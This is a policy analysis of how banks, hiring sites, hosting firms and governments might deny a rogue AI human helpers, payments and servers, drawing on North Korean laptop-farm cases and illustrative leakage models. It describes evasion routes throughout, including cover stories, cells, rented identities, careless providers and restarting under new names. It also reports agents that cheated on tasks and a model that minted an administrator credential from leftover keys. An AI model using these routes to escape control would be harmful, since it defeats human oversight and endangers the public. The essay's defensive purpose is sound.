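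Governments would therefore be wise to publish the text of every warning and the evidence behind it, and to let consumer groups, unions and hiring sites deliver most of the warnings. Governments should not use covert chatbots. They should also stay out of the argument over whether AI systems deserve rights, on which people can reasonably disagree. Lopez, who found most of the personas she studied harmful, regards open campaigning for AI rights as legitimate. Petitioning a company to preserve a model, as GPT-4o's users did, is a lawful alternative to hiding one.

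## How much gets through when the controls are combined

A rogue AI would face several of these controls at once, but nobody has yet tested the combination on an AI. North Korea's remote IT workers are the closest comparison. Sanctions shut their government out of American banks and bar American companies from hiring them, yet companies have unknowingly hired them for years.

### How the North Korean scheme works

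North Korea trains thousands of men in software development and stations them in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026). They apply for remote jobs as Americans, using real people's names and documents. The network steals some of these identities, rents others from people who need money, and buys others from dealers. The Justice Department said one dealer, a Ukrainian named Didenko, pleaded guilty after selling American identities to overseas workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies.

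Besides a name, the worker needs a local helper, because the employer will post a laptop to an American address. The helper receives it, keeps it switched on at home and lets the worker operate it from abroad. Investigators call a home with a collection of these laptops a laptop farm. The helper may also set up a company to vouch for the worker, receive his salary in its bank account and send most of it overseas.

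Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two men from New Jersey, did all of this from about 2021 to October 2024. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) reports that their network used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who kept laptops at home. The pair's shell companies had no staff and did no business, but their accounts took in millions of dollars from employers. The helpers collected nearly $700,000, about 14% of the $5 million the scheme raised for North Korea. Moving drug money from the Netherlands to Colombia cost about the same share.

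Other helpers ran smaller operations. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* describes Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who worked separately. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports charges in October 2026 against two more people, who prosecutors say had been helping since 2019.

| Helpers | Period | Companies deceived | Raised for North Korea | Outcome |
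|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–2024 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 9 years; 7 years 8 months |
| Knoot and Prince | 2020–2024 | Nearly 70 | More than $1.2 million | 18 months each |
| Two men charged in 2026 | 2019–2026 (alleged) | About 70 | More than $3 million (alleged) | Charged |

An Arizona woman's operation affected another 300 companies. Together with Didenko's customers, these cases account for nearly 600 companies, though some may appear in more than one case. American courts have convicted at least seven helpers, including a serving soldier.

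The whole programme earns far more than these cases suggest. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) reports a US Treasury estimate that the North Korean regime takes most of the workers' wages, which bring it hundreds of millions of dollars. The $800 million in the headline of the Korea Daily's *North Korean Laptop Farm* (2026) cannot be the size of the case against the two men charged that month. Theft brings in more than wages do. North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, the largest annual total on record, according to the Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*.

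### Which checks caught them

Document checks worked poorly because the documents often belonged to real people with clean records. The security company KnowBe4 interviewed one applicant by video, ran a background check and hired him. The company caught him when its security software detected malware that he loaded onto his new computer as soon as it arrived.

Stealing an identity also creates a victim who may complain. Most of the pay from Knoot's laptop farm was reported to the tax authorities under the names of the Americans whose identities the workers were using. Any of those Americans could discover the fraud when they got a tax demand for a job they had never held. Someone who has rented out their identity would expect the demand and keep quiet.

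The largest raids against the North Korean IT worker scheme have targeted the homes of helpers in the United States, which American police can reach. The Justice Department runs an initiative against these helpers. Police raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states in 2025, and in September 2026 they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Authorities have acted against the money at a later stage of the scheme. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes sanctions on a Russian who had allegedly converted about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company since 2024.

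It took years to catch these helpers, but individual jobs may have ended much sooner. The Wangs' network raised about $50,000 per company, the two men charged in 2026 allegedly raised about $43,000, and Knoot and Prince raised about $17,000. American software developers commonly earn more than $100,000 a year, so the average job probably lasted months. The employers may have become suspicious or just been unhappy with the work. The network seems to survive by finding new jobs as it loses old ones.

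There is little sign that the arrests have reduced these operations. The security firm CrowdStrike told Fortune that their volume doubled in 2025, the same year as the raids in 16 states. Some of the increase may come from companies getting better at spotting the workers.

### Where the comparison fails

A state houses and protects these workers, sets their earnings targets and lets them try again after a failure. When the police seized the devices in Texas, the men using them lost access to their employers, but they were still free and could apply elsewhere. A rogue AI, by contrast, might be running on a machine that the police seize, and the raid would end it if it had no other copy.

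North Korea's workers also have to pass as employees, first in interviews and then in months of meetings with colleagues. A rogue AI would more often offer jobs than seek them, and hiring sites check clients less carefully than workers. It could also rent a server without meeting anyone. So its attempts might get through more often than North Korea's.

This difference has narrowed, because the North Koreans now hire people too. According to an FBI advisory that Greig summarises, they pay freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and nearby countries a fraction of the salary to do the work. They also look for Americans under financial stress and pay them to appear on camera, verify identities, and even take drug tests and give fingerprints. The North Koreans usually claim to be East Asians who need a temporary presence in the United States, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.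 A rogue AI could make similar offers and tell similar stories.

### Searching for a careless provider

The North Korean figures leave out refused applications, and nobody outside the network knows how many there were. The FBI says that the network pays freelancers to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible in a given time. If 100 successful applications took 10,000 attempts, employers stopped 99% of the attempts, but if they took 500, employers stopped 80%.

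A small model can show how much such differences matter. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a rogue AI, so the results are useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how much help an AI would get.

Suppose an AI tries to rent a server from one hosting company after another, and a share *q* of the companies fail to check their customers. The chance that *n* companies all refuse is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the AI's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 5% and the AI asks 100 companies, its chance is 99.4%.

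| Companies that fail to check (illustrative) | Success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing carelessness from 5% to 1% would be a great achievement for a regulator, but an AI could make up for it by sending five times as many requests, which is easy for software. Roughly one in ten emails to firms that set up shell companies got an offer that required no identification, so assuming 5% is not wildly pessimistic.

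How much gets through depends more on the careless companies than on the average company's standards. Imagine 200 hosting companies, of which ten are careless (again, illustrative numbers). An AI that contacts them in random order will find a careless one after about 18 requests on average. If a regulator reforms five of the ten, the AI will need about 34. Even if only one careless company is left, the AI will find it after about 100 requests on average, though that company may have too few machines to support a large operation. Raising standards across the industry therefore does less than finding the last few offenders and shutting them down. Inspectors can look for them by posing as customers, as the AI would.

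Another approach is to make each attempt expensive. At *q* = 5%, the AI can expect 19 refusals before its first success. If each refusal froze a deposit of, say, $500, those refusals would tie up about $9,500. Honest customers would need a quick way to recover their deposits after a mistaken refusal, and it should be one the AI can't use.

The formula also assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same identity-checking service, an applicant who failed at one company would fail at the others, so applying to 99 more would not help. But an applicant who fooled the service once could get into all of them. Shared checks therefore work well against clumsy forgeries but poorly against a rented identity.

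### When refusals lead to reports

In the search model, a refusal only delays the AI. Suppose instead that a company reports a refused applicant with chance *r*, and that a report ends the attempt because other companies see it. On each request, the company accepts the AI with chance *q*, refuses and reports it with chance (1 − *q*)*r*, or refuses without reporting it, in which case the AI tries again. If the AI can keep trying indefinitely, its chance of succeeding before a company reports it is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

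| Companies that fail to check (illustrative) | Refusals reported (illustrative) | AI succeeds before a report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

Better checks make a large difference once companies report the requests they refuse. Halving the number of careless companies helps about as much as doubling the share of refusals that careful companies report. The AI can no longer compensate by asking more companies, because each request carries another chance of being reported.

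A hosting company that turns away a strange customer has little reason to tell its competitors. Reports would also have to be fast, because a report that other companies read the following week won't stop an AI that can send 100 requests in an afternoon.

False reports would cap *r*, just as false alarms limit checks on small payments. Companies would do better to report specific warning signs, such as one face on several passports, and accept missing some attempts.

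The weakest assumption is that a report ends the attempt, because an AI can start again under a new name. At *q* = 5% and *r* = 10%, it has a 34% chance of succeeding with one identity, but an 88% chance of succeeding with at least one of five if nobody connects them. Reports therefore need to include something harder to change than a name, such as a face, a payment address or a delivery address.

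The Wangs' network used at least 80 identities, but many of the laptops went to a small group of hosts. If employers or couriers had compared addresses, they might have noticed that unrelated employees shared one. The Texas case would have been harder to spot this way, since the police found fewer than five devices per home on average, and a house with four work laptops may just contain a family.

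Closing an AI's accounts may not remove all the access it gained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI test run in which a model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Investigators who remove one agent would also have to find and cancel anything it left behind that a successor could use.

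### One identity, three controls

How much combined controls help depends on whether the same attempts get past each of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank, a hiring site and a hosting company each stop 90% of attempts. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%). But if the same rented identity can pass all three checks, as many as 10% could get through, in which case the second and third controls add nothing.

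The true figure could easily lie in between. If passing the first check raised the chance of passing each later one to 50%, which is also an illustrative figure, 2.5% would get through.

| How the three controls fail (illustrative) | Attempts that get through | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 10% |
| Passing one makes passing the next more likely | 2.5% | 92% |
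| The same identities pass all three | 10% | Over 99.9% |

The North Korean scheme is closer to the bottom of this table than the top. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, says the Wangs' method worked because it combined an American person, an American address and a front company, each of which made the others more believable. He also says that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds. An employer that counts the agency's check as a second control therefore has only one control, or none.

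Some members of the Wangs' conspiracy allegedly used background-check firms to choose whose identities to steal, since the firms can show a thief which people have clean records and would pass a check. Checks that require a physical person can also fail, because a helper can give his own fingerprints.

A real person who is willing to help a rogue AI may get it past most of the controls that might be used against it. He could pass a bank's KYC check, hold a personhood credential, be named as the principal in an agent credential and satisfy a hiring site's check on its client. Each control still helps against forged identities, and a limit on accounts per person makes the AI find more people. But because the same person may get past all four controls, multiplying their leakage rates together would underestimate how much gets through.

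A more independent control would look for warning signs that remain even when the passport is genuine. KnowBe4's software caught its new employee because of what he did with the computer, despite his borrowed identity. A bank can ask why a new company receives money only from wallets with no history, and a hosting company can ask why a start-up with no product or customers needs dozens of servers. Friends and relatives may notice changes in a helper that no company would see.

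Controls that look for unusual patterns tend to work later than identity checks. By the time a pattern appears, the first payment has gone out or the first server has been running for a week. These controls are also harder to standardise, because a genuine start-up can look unusual too. Still, adding one of them could help more than adding two document checks, even if it stopped a smaller share of attempts when tested alone.

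Restarting under a new name is also harder when each new name requires a new person. An AI with one willing helper can present him to many companies, but once they share reports about his face or address, it has to recruit someone else. Independent checks and shared reports therefore strengthen each other, as long as companies do not treat a report as proof and lock an innocent person out of every bank.

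### How long can helpers keep quiet?

Recruiting more people gives a rogue AI more ways to pass the checks, but it also creates more potential informers. If each of *m* helpers independently has a chance *p* of informing, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. For illustration, if *p* is 1% over the whole operation, that chance is 95% with five helpers, 37% with 100 and 0.7% with 500.

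A small increase in *p* therefore does the most damage to a large operation. If *p* is 2%, the chance that 100 helpers all stay silent falls to 13%. This is a good reason to spend money on hotlines and amnesties even if very few helpers would use them.

If 90% of the 500 helpers think they have done an ordinary delivery or received an ordinary payment, only 50 can knowingly inform, and the chance that nobody informs rises from 0.7% to about 60%. The 90% is illustrative, but an AI that split its work into innocent-looking jobs could plausibly reach it. Warnings on hiring sites and messages to people who worked for a suspect account would help by alerting some of the other 450, who could then report what they had seen.

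The helpers' decisions may not be independent either. If they have all heard the same cover story, they may all believe it. If we assume, again for illustration, a 50% chance that the story convinces everyone, then the chance that they all stay silent is at least 50%, however many people the AI hires. Fear could have a similar effect. The FBI says that North Korean workers have hired people to intimidate laptop-farm operators at their homes, and an AI with money could do the same.

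One informer may also know about only a small part of the operation. If the 500 helpers are divided into 50 groups of ten, there is a 99.3% chance that somebody will inform, but on average only about five groups will contain an informer. If nothing connects the groups, the AI loses about a tenth of its helpers and can replace them. To get from one group to the next, investigators would need to follow payments, shared suppliers or the accounts that recruited people. Whoever runs a reward scheme should therefore judge a tip by how much it exposes, because the scheme could receive many tips while the operation kept growing.

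### Does growth make a rogue AI easier to find?

Before METR reported finding no decisive barrier to a large rogue population, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) worried in *Here is a little Q&A* that an AI able to copy itself could become like an endemic virus. If a graphics processor costs $1 an hour to rent and the AI can earn $1 an hour with it, each copy can pay for itself and then for others. The AI could hide on local computers after a crackdown, and would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

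The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in the same discussion that such an AI would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting attempts to find it and shut it down. If it spent a lot of money, it would also have to fool the police. "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are," he wrote. He thought it would be hard to stop rogue AIs from committing crimes, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

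METR's Hjalmar Wijk disagreed about the computing power. In his view, large numbers of suitable chips were already scattered around the world untracked, and many sellers sold or rented them out with very little checking. A rogue AI could recruit people to buy chips in shops or set up fake AI start-ups, and could use intermediaries to take deliveries. Other countries might stay lax even if the United States and its allies became strict. Wijk also expected that an AI could find hosting companies that asked few questions, or put machines in ordinary offices. If it operated as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, the police might never find them all.

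Wijk's argument depends on the search model, in which one careless seller is enough, and on dividing helpers into groups. But all three of his ways of acquiring chips need human helpers to go into the shop, sign for the parcel or found the start-up. Controls on helpers therefore apply to the steps he thinks would be hard to block, though an AI that hacked into computers would avoid the controls.

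The two also agreed on more than their exchange might suggest. Wijk accepted that governments could limit the size of rogue operations, and did not claim that rogue AIs could get even 5% of the world's chips. He argued only that an AI of roughly human ability would be difficult to eliminate completely. The silence calculation supports both of them, because an AI with 500 helpers probably has an informer among them and one with five probably does not.

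How many chips an AI needs depends on the model it runs. In a rough calculation for the same discussion, Wijk imagined a very large model spread over 20 servers with eight chips each. At Segerie and Gédéon's illustrative price of $1 per chip per hour, the 160 chips would cost about $115,000 a month. The Wangs needed 80 stolen identities, a set of shell companies and more than 100 deceived employers to raise a little over $100,000 a month. An AI that needed that much income from ordinary jobs would leave investigators plenty of evidence, although the Wangs' scheme lasted more than three years.

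Wijk cautiously estimated that those 160 chips could produce about 15,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. That is enough for 300 agents working at once if each writes 50 tokens a second. This supports the objection of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that no human organisation has ever had so much skilled labour available. Many agents could look for careless companies and keep up convincing conversations with helpers without adding anyone who might talk. Ngo's rule that more labour means more exposure therefore fits human labour better than copies of an AI.

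A smaller model that fits on a single eight-chip server would cost less than $6,000 a month at the same illustrative price. One or two ordinary remote jobs could pay for that, so the model could avoid crime altogether. A reply to *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* suggests that an AI earning money legally, by freelancing or selling software, would be much harder to detect because its customers would be satisfied and have no reason to complain to the police.

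The July 2026 incident is the closest we have to a test of whether large numbers of agents stand out. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that, until METR's review, people thought one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, not hundreds. A large group can evidently do a lot before anyone realises how large it is. But these agents did not have to make themselves visible to banks, sellers or landlords.

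Agents inside AI companies were also careless about concealment. METR, quoted by 80,000 Hours, found that they often cheated flagrantly on difficult tasks. Wijk's cells would have to hide much more carefully, with no shared habits or accounts that link one cell to another. That is hard for copies of the same model, which may all make the same mistake.

How much investigators can see depends a good deal on their legal powers. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting an AI that is copying itself across computer systems as low for outsiders but high for people with regulatory access to the companies' data. Ngo's argument is therefore much stronger in a country where regulators can inspect hosting companies' records.

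The evidence favours Ngo on growth, since controls on helpers could plausibly keep a rogue AI small, especially if it needs a steady income and many machines. But it favours Wijk on survival, since the controls could not guarantee that no rogue AIs survived. Ngo and Greenblatt differed on whether that would be good enough. Ngo expected small rogue AIs to fall further and further behind the leading companies' models, which would have far more computing power. Greenblatt agreed that this was likely, but worried that if governments wanted to slow AI development, capable rogue AIs would not slow down with everyone else. He guessed that their existence might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

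## What it would take to put the controls in force

No single authority could put all of these controls into force. A hiring site can see the jobs a client posts but not where the client's money comes from, a bank can see the money but not the jobs, and the police may see neither until somebody complains. The table shows what each of the main parties could do, mostly under American law.

| Who | Legal power | Technical means | Reason to act |
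|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Can refuse customers and question payments | Good at checking documents, poor at recognising agents | Strong, because regulators fine them |
| Card networks | Can set terms for banks and, through them, shops | Can recognise agents that sign their requests | Mixed, because they dislike fraud but earn fees when agents shop |
| Stablecoin issuers | Can freeze tokens, and must obey lawful orders to do so | Can freeze any address they know about | Strong after an order, weak before one |
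| Hiring sites | Can refuse any client | Can see every job a client posts | Weak, because clients bring in the money |
| AI companies | Can cut off customers and shut down their own systems | None over a copy running elsewhere | Strong, though admitting an escape is embarrassing |
| Police | Can search homes and seize machines with a warrant | Can follow payments once they have a lead | Weak unless they suspect a crime |
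| Foreign governments | Full power on their own territory | Vary widely | Vary widely |

Hiring sites would probably need a law to make them check clients, because a site that checked them alone could lose business to its rivals. Card networks can change what companies do without a law. In October 2015 the American networks made shops without chip readers responsible for losses from counterfeit cards, and most shops installed the readers over the next few years. A network could similarly make any shop or payment company that accepts an agent without a credential pay for the resulting fraud. This would help fraud victims more than it would stop a rogue AI from hiring people, because someone who is paid as promised for plugging in a computer has no reason to complain.

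Stablecoin issuers have the clearest legal duties. The GENIUS Act requires them to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding notes that some of these requirements go beyond what banks face. A rule that the US Treasury proposed in April 2026 would require issuers to be able to freeze tokens even when the holder had never dealt with the issuer. But issuers would not have to monitor such holders' transactions, according to another law firm, Sidley.

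It is unclear who would find a rogue AI's wallet. Bollinger and colleagues found that no institution brings together network traffic, financial records and the other evidence that might reveal an escaped AI. A bank, a cloud company and a hiring site could each hold part of the evidence without having enough to act on.

Foreign governments could undo much of this work by letting an AI rent or buy what American companies refuse it. FATF can put pressure on them through its "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The risk of being listed gives most governments a good reason to pass the laws FATF wants, but it would do little to influence one that had decided to shelter a rogue AI for its own purposes.

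### Plans for losing control of an AI

In 2025, RAND had analysts and current and former American officials role-play a meeting of the president's national security team. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. The players first had to advise the president on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

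The players said that the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan. They wanted ways to shut down compromised machines, a back channel to China, and backups for essential services. Finance came up as one of the services the AI might damage. None of the five plans they asked for would stop the AI from paying or hiring people.

A more detailed scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) has the same gap. It identifies five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Researchers who study autonomous hacking agents have suggested letting only registered agents make payments above some threshold, but they don't explain how a government would impose this limit in an emergency.

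These planners have in mind emergencies such as an AI taking over factories, which helps explain the gap. An AI that had done so would have little need to pay human helpers. Controls on helpers would be most useful much earlier, when officials might not agree that there was an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes five severity levels that could help governments decide when to step in.

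China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Future Society, a nonprofit, says no US federal plan covers what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. However, California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents.

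Several bills in Congress would give the American government new powers, mainly over AI companies. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems shut down and fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November.

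The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A shutdown order to a developer also could not stop a copy running on someone else's machines.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is only slightly more relevant to denying a rogue AI human helpers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the act would have NIST develop standards for finding AI agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them and cutting off their access. These standards could help a bank find a stray agent among its own software, but they would not help it determine whether a customer paying a stranger was a person.

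### Standing rules and emergency orders

Standing controls, such as a bank's identity check, apply to everyone all the time, while emergency controls take effect only when a government declares an incident. Emergency controls spare honest people most of the inconvenience, but they are useless until somebody recognises the danger, and the misbehaviour at OpenAI continued for more than two months.

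SC Media's *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* similarly objects that by the time anyone uses a shutdown power, the AI has already acted. It therefore favours limiting what each agent can reach from the start. An emergency shutdown could also do a lot of damage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes a security executive who expects small companies to suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

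Standing rules would be a small burden for most people. If ten million people each spent only a minute linking a shopping agent to an account that already had their identity on file, they would spend about 167,000 hours in total. The burden would be far greater for people who had no suitable account or document. If they made up 1% of the ten million, 100,000 people could not use an agent wherever the rule applied.

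The two kinds of control also depend on each other. A government can halt payments from unverified agents without disrupting everyone else only if most honest agents already have credentials.

### A 72-hour halt on payments

Suppose investigators discover that a rogue AI is paying people in several American states to set up computers, and the government responds by halting all payments from unverified AI agents to individuals for 72 hours. This measure and the numbers of payments below are illustrative.

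It isn't clear who could order the halt. A law from the banking panic of March 1933 lets the Treasury secretary, with the president's approval, restrict the business of banks in the Federal Reserve System during an emergency, but it would not cover hiring sites. A 1977 law on economic emergencies covers many more kinds of transaction, but only when there is a foreign interest in the property and the threat comes largely from abroad. A rogue AI running in Ohio might meet neither condition. Congress would probably have to pass a law granting a suitable power in advance.

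Banks would then have to work out which payments to hold. A payment message does not usually show whether a person or an AI agent started the payment. Banks could recognise agents with credentials, but the order exempts those. To catch the others, banks would have to hold any automated-looking payment to an individual. That could include ordinary payroll, so the order would need an exception for established employers.

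Hiring sites built for agents could follow the order more easily, because they can see which clients use their programming interface and can keep those clients' money in escrow. Stablecoin issuers would find it harder. Some can pause every transfer of their token, but that would also block exchanges and millions of people who have never used an agent. To block only some transfers, they would need a list of wallets. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) explains that issuers would have to freeze a token or wallet only if it could be identified with "reasonable particularity", so an order against "all unverified agents" probably would not qualify.

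The halt would stop many lawful payments. In October 2026 Meta said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, its personal agent, in a month and a half. Such agents probably buy mostly from shops, and the halt would not affect those purchases. But if one in 20 of those users had an agent due to pay a cleaner, a babysitter or a private seller during the three days, and none of the agents had credentials, banks would hold 500,000 payments. If the rogue AI made another 50, banks would be holding 10,000 lawful payments for each one from the rogue AI. If nine in ten of the users' agents already had credentials, they would be holding 1,000 for each.

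Many payments would also get through the halt. It would miss a helper who sends money by hand from his own account, because he is not an agent, and an AI using a borrowed credential, because it would count as verified. Bitcoin payments between self-held wallets would continue, as would payments through countries that did not join the halt. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Those arrangements might help governments act together, though probably not within hours.

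The AI could also wait out a 72-hour halt, since most people who have agreed to plug in a computer will still do it if they are paid three days late. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which interrupt a process briefly and then reset, from measures that officials escalate step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is over. Circuit breakers are better suited to accidents, and escalating measures to an AI that is actively resisting. A 72-hour halt is a circuit breaker, so it would be poorly suited to a rogue AI unless the government could extend it.

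The halt might still be quite a good way to find the rogue AI's payments. Banks could ask each agent's owner to confirm the payment, and could tell the recipient why the money was late. Most honest owners would presumably reply quickly, leaving investigators with a much shorter list of unclaimed payments. Some recipients might then realise that they did not know who had hired them. The delay itself would be most useful just after the police had seized some of the AI's machines, when it needed people to set up replacements quickly.

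### The cost of checking everyone

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated in 2023 that financial institutions spend about $206 billion a year worldwide complying with rules against financial crime. In the figures behind Pol's assessment, the cost is above $300 billion. A check on agents that raised spending by 1% would cost about $2 billion a year on the first estimate and more than $3 billion on the second. That would be cheap if the check stopped a dangerous AI, but expensive if clerks completed it without looking.

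Those budgets leave out the people whom banks stop serving. A bank that fears a fine can drop a whole class of customers instead of checking them individually, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest one serving Somalia. Somalis abroad were sending home more than $1 billion a year and had few other ways to do it. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order that kept its account open, but not all smaller firms could afford to go to court.

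Whole countries can lose access in the same way. Banks send money abroad through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for them in other countries. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Low profits explain some of the decline, so compliance rules are not the only cause.

Banks might well respond to a rule about rogue AIs by refusing every AI agent, much as worried banks tended to refuse shell companies. A blind customer who uses an agent because the bank's website is hard to navigate would then lose a useful service. Exclusion could also make the controls less effective, because people who have lost their bank accounts may be less willing to report a suspicious client, just as resettlement often turned villagers against the government that moved them.

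Shops face a similar choice, because a shop that blocks everything automated will lose real sales, according to an October 2026 article on Mondaq. Credentials would help shops recognise honest agents but would make customers less anonymous. If a customer's agent has to identify her every time it pays, it leaves a record of the books she buys and the campaigns she supports. A rogue AI doesn't recruit helpers by buying books, so lawmakers could limit the identification requirement to hiring people and paying individuals.

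### Acting before agents are everywhere

The American telephone network shows how hard it can be to add identification late. Caller ID was widely used for decades before phone companies began to sign calls digitally to show that the number was genuine. Regulators required the largest companies to do so by mid-2021, but older parts of the network could not carry the signatures. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received about 58 billion automated calls in 2019 and about 53 billion in 2024. Many of these were legal, such as reminders from pharmacies, but the signatures clearly did not end the problem.

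Payments may be heading the same way. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* says most businesses already have to adapt identity and fraud controls they built to keep automation out. Its author works for a company that sells identity checks, so he has an interest in making the matter seem urgent. Still, Muse's growth suggests that a standard adopted in 2028 would have to accommodate far more agents than one adopted now.

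If governments act early, they risk requiring something that doesn't work. The technology still falls short of NIST's principles, and nobody has tested agent credentials against a determined rogue AI. A reasonable compromise would be to settle first what would be hardest to add later. Banks and card networks could agree to reserve a field in every payment message for an agent's credential, and decide later which credentials to accept and when to require them.

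### Large firms and repressive governments

Compliance rules tend to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that in 2018, complying with anti-money-laundering rules accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Rules for agents could have a similar effect. Visa, Mastercard and Ant are working on common standards, and if shops came to accept only agents that met them, a start-up with a better agent would need approval from its competitors' partners. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer might have no company to vouch for them.

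Regulators could prevent this by requiring networks to accept credentials from any qualified issuer. But each additional issuer might be careless, so regulators would have to inspect small issuers closely, and perhaps pay for the inspections to keep the fees from driving them out of the market.

Governments have already used emergency powers over payments against their own citizens. In February 2022 Canada's government ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in blockades against Covid-19 restrictions. Banks froze roughly 280 accounts within days, without a court order. Canada has independent courts, but it took almost two years for a federal court to rule, in 2024, that the government had acted unreasonably in declaring the emergency and had violated constitutional rights. In 2020 Nigeria's central bank froze the accounts of 20 people and organisations linked to protests against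 police brutality, saying it suspected terrorist financing.

The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* proposes limits on what US state governors could do in an AI emergency. A governor would need objective evidence, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. The emergency would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. The law would also specify which powers the governor could use.

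These limits would suit a payment halt well. An independent body could confirm that an AI was paying people before the halt began, and Congress could vote on any long extension. This partly conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep measures in place until the threat is over, because legislators may tire of a halt before investigators have found every copy of the AI. But a patient AI could send most of the blocked payments later, so ending the halt too soon would probably do less harm than letting a government keep it indefinitely.

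Time limits do less to prevent the abuse of standing controls. A register that lets police find the person behind an agent would also let them find a journalist who used an agent to pay a source. Where judges are independent, courts can require a warrant for each search. A repressive government could adopt the same technical standard without the warrants and point out that democracies had designed it.
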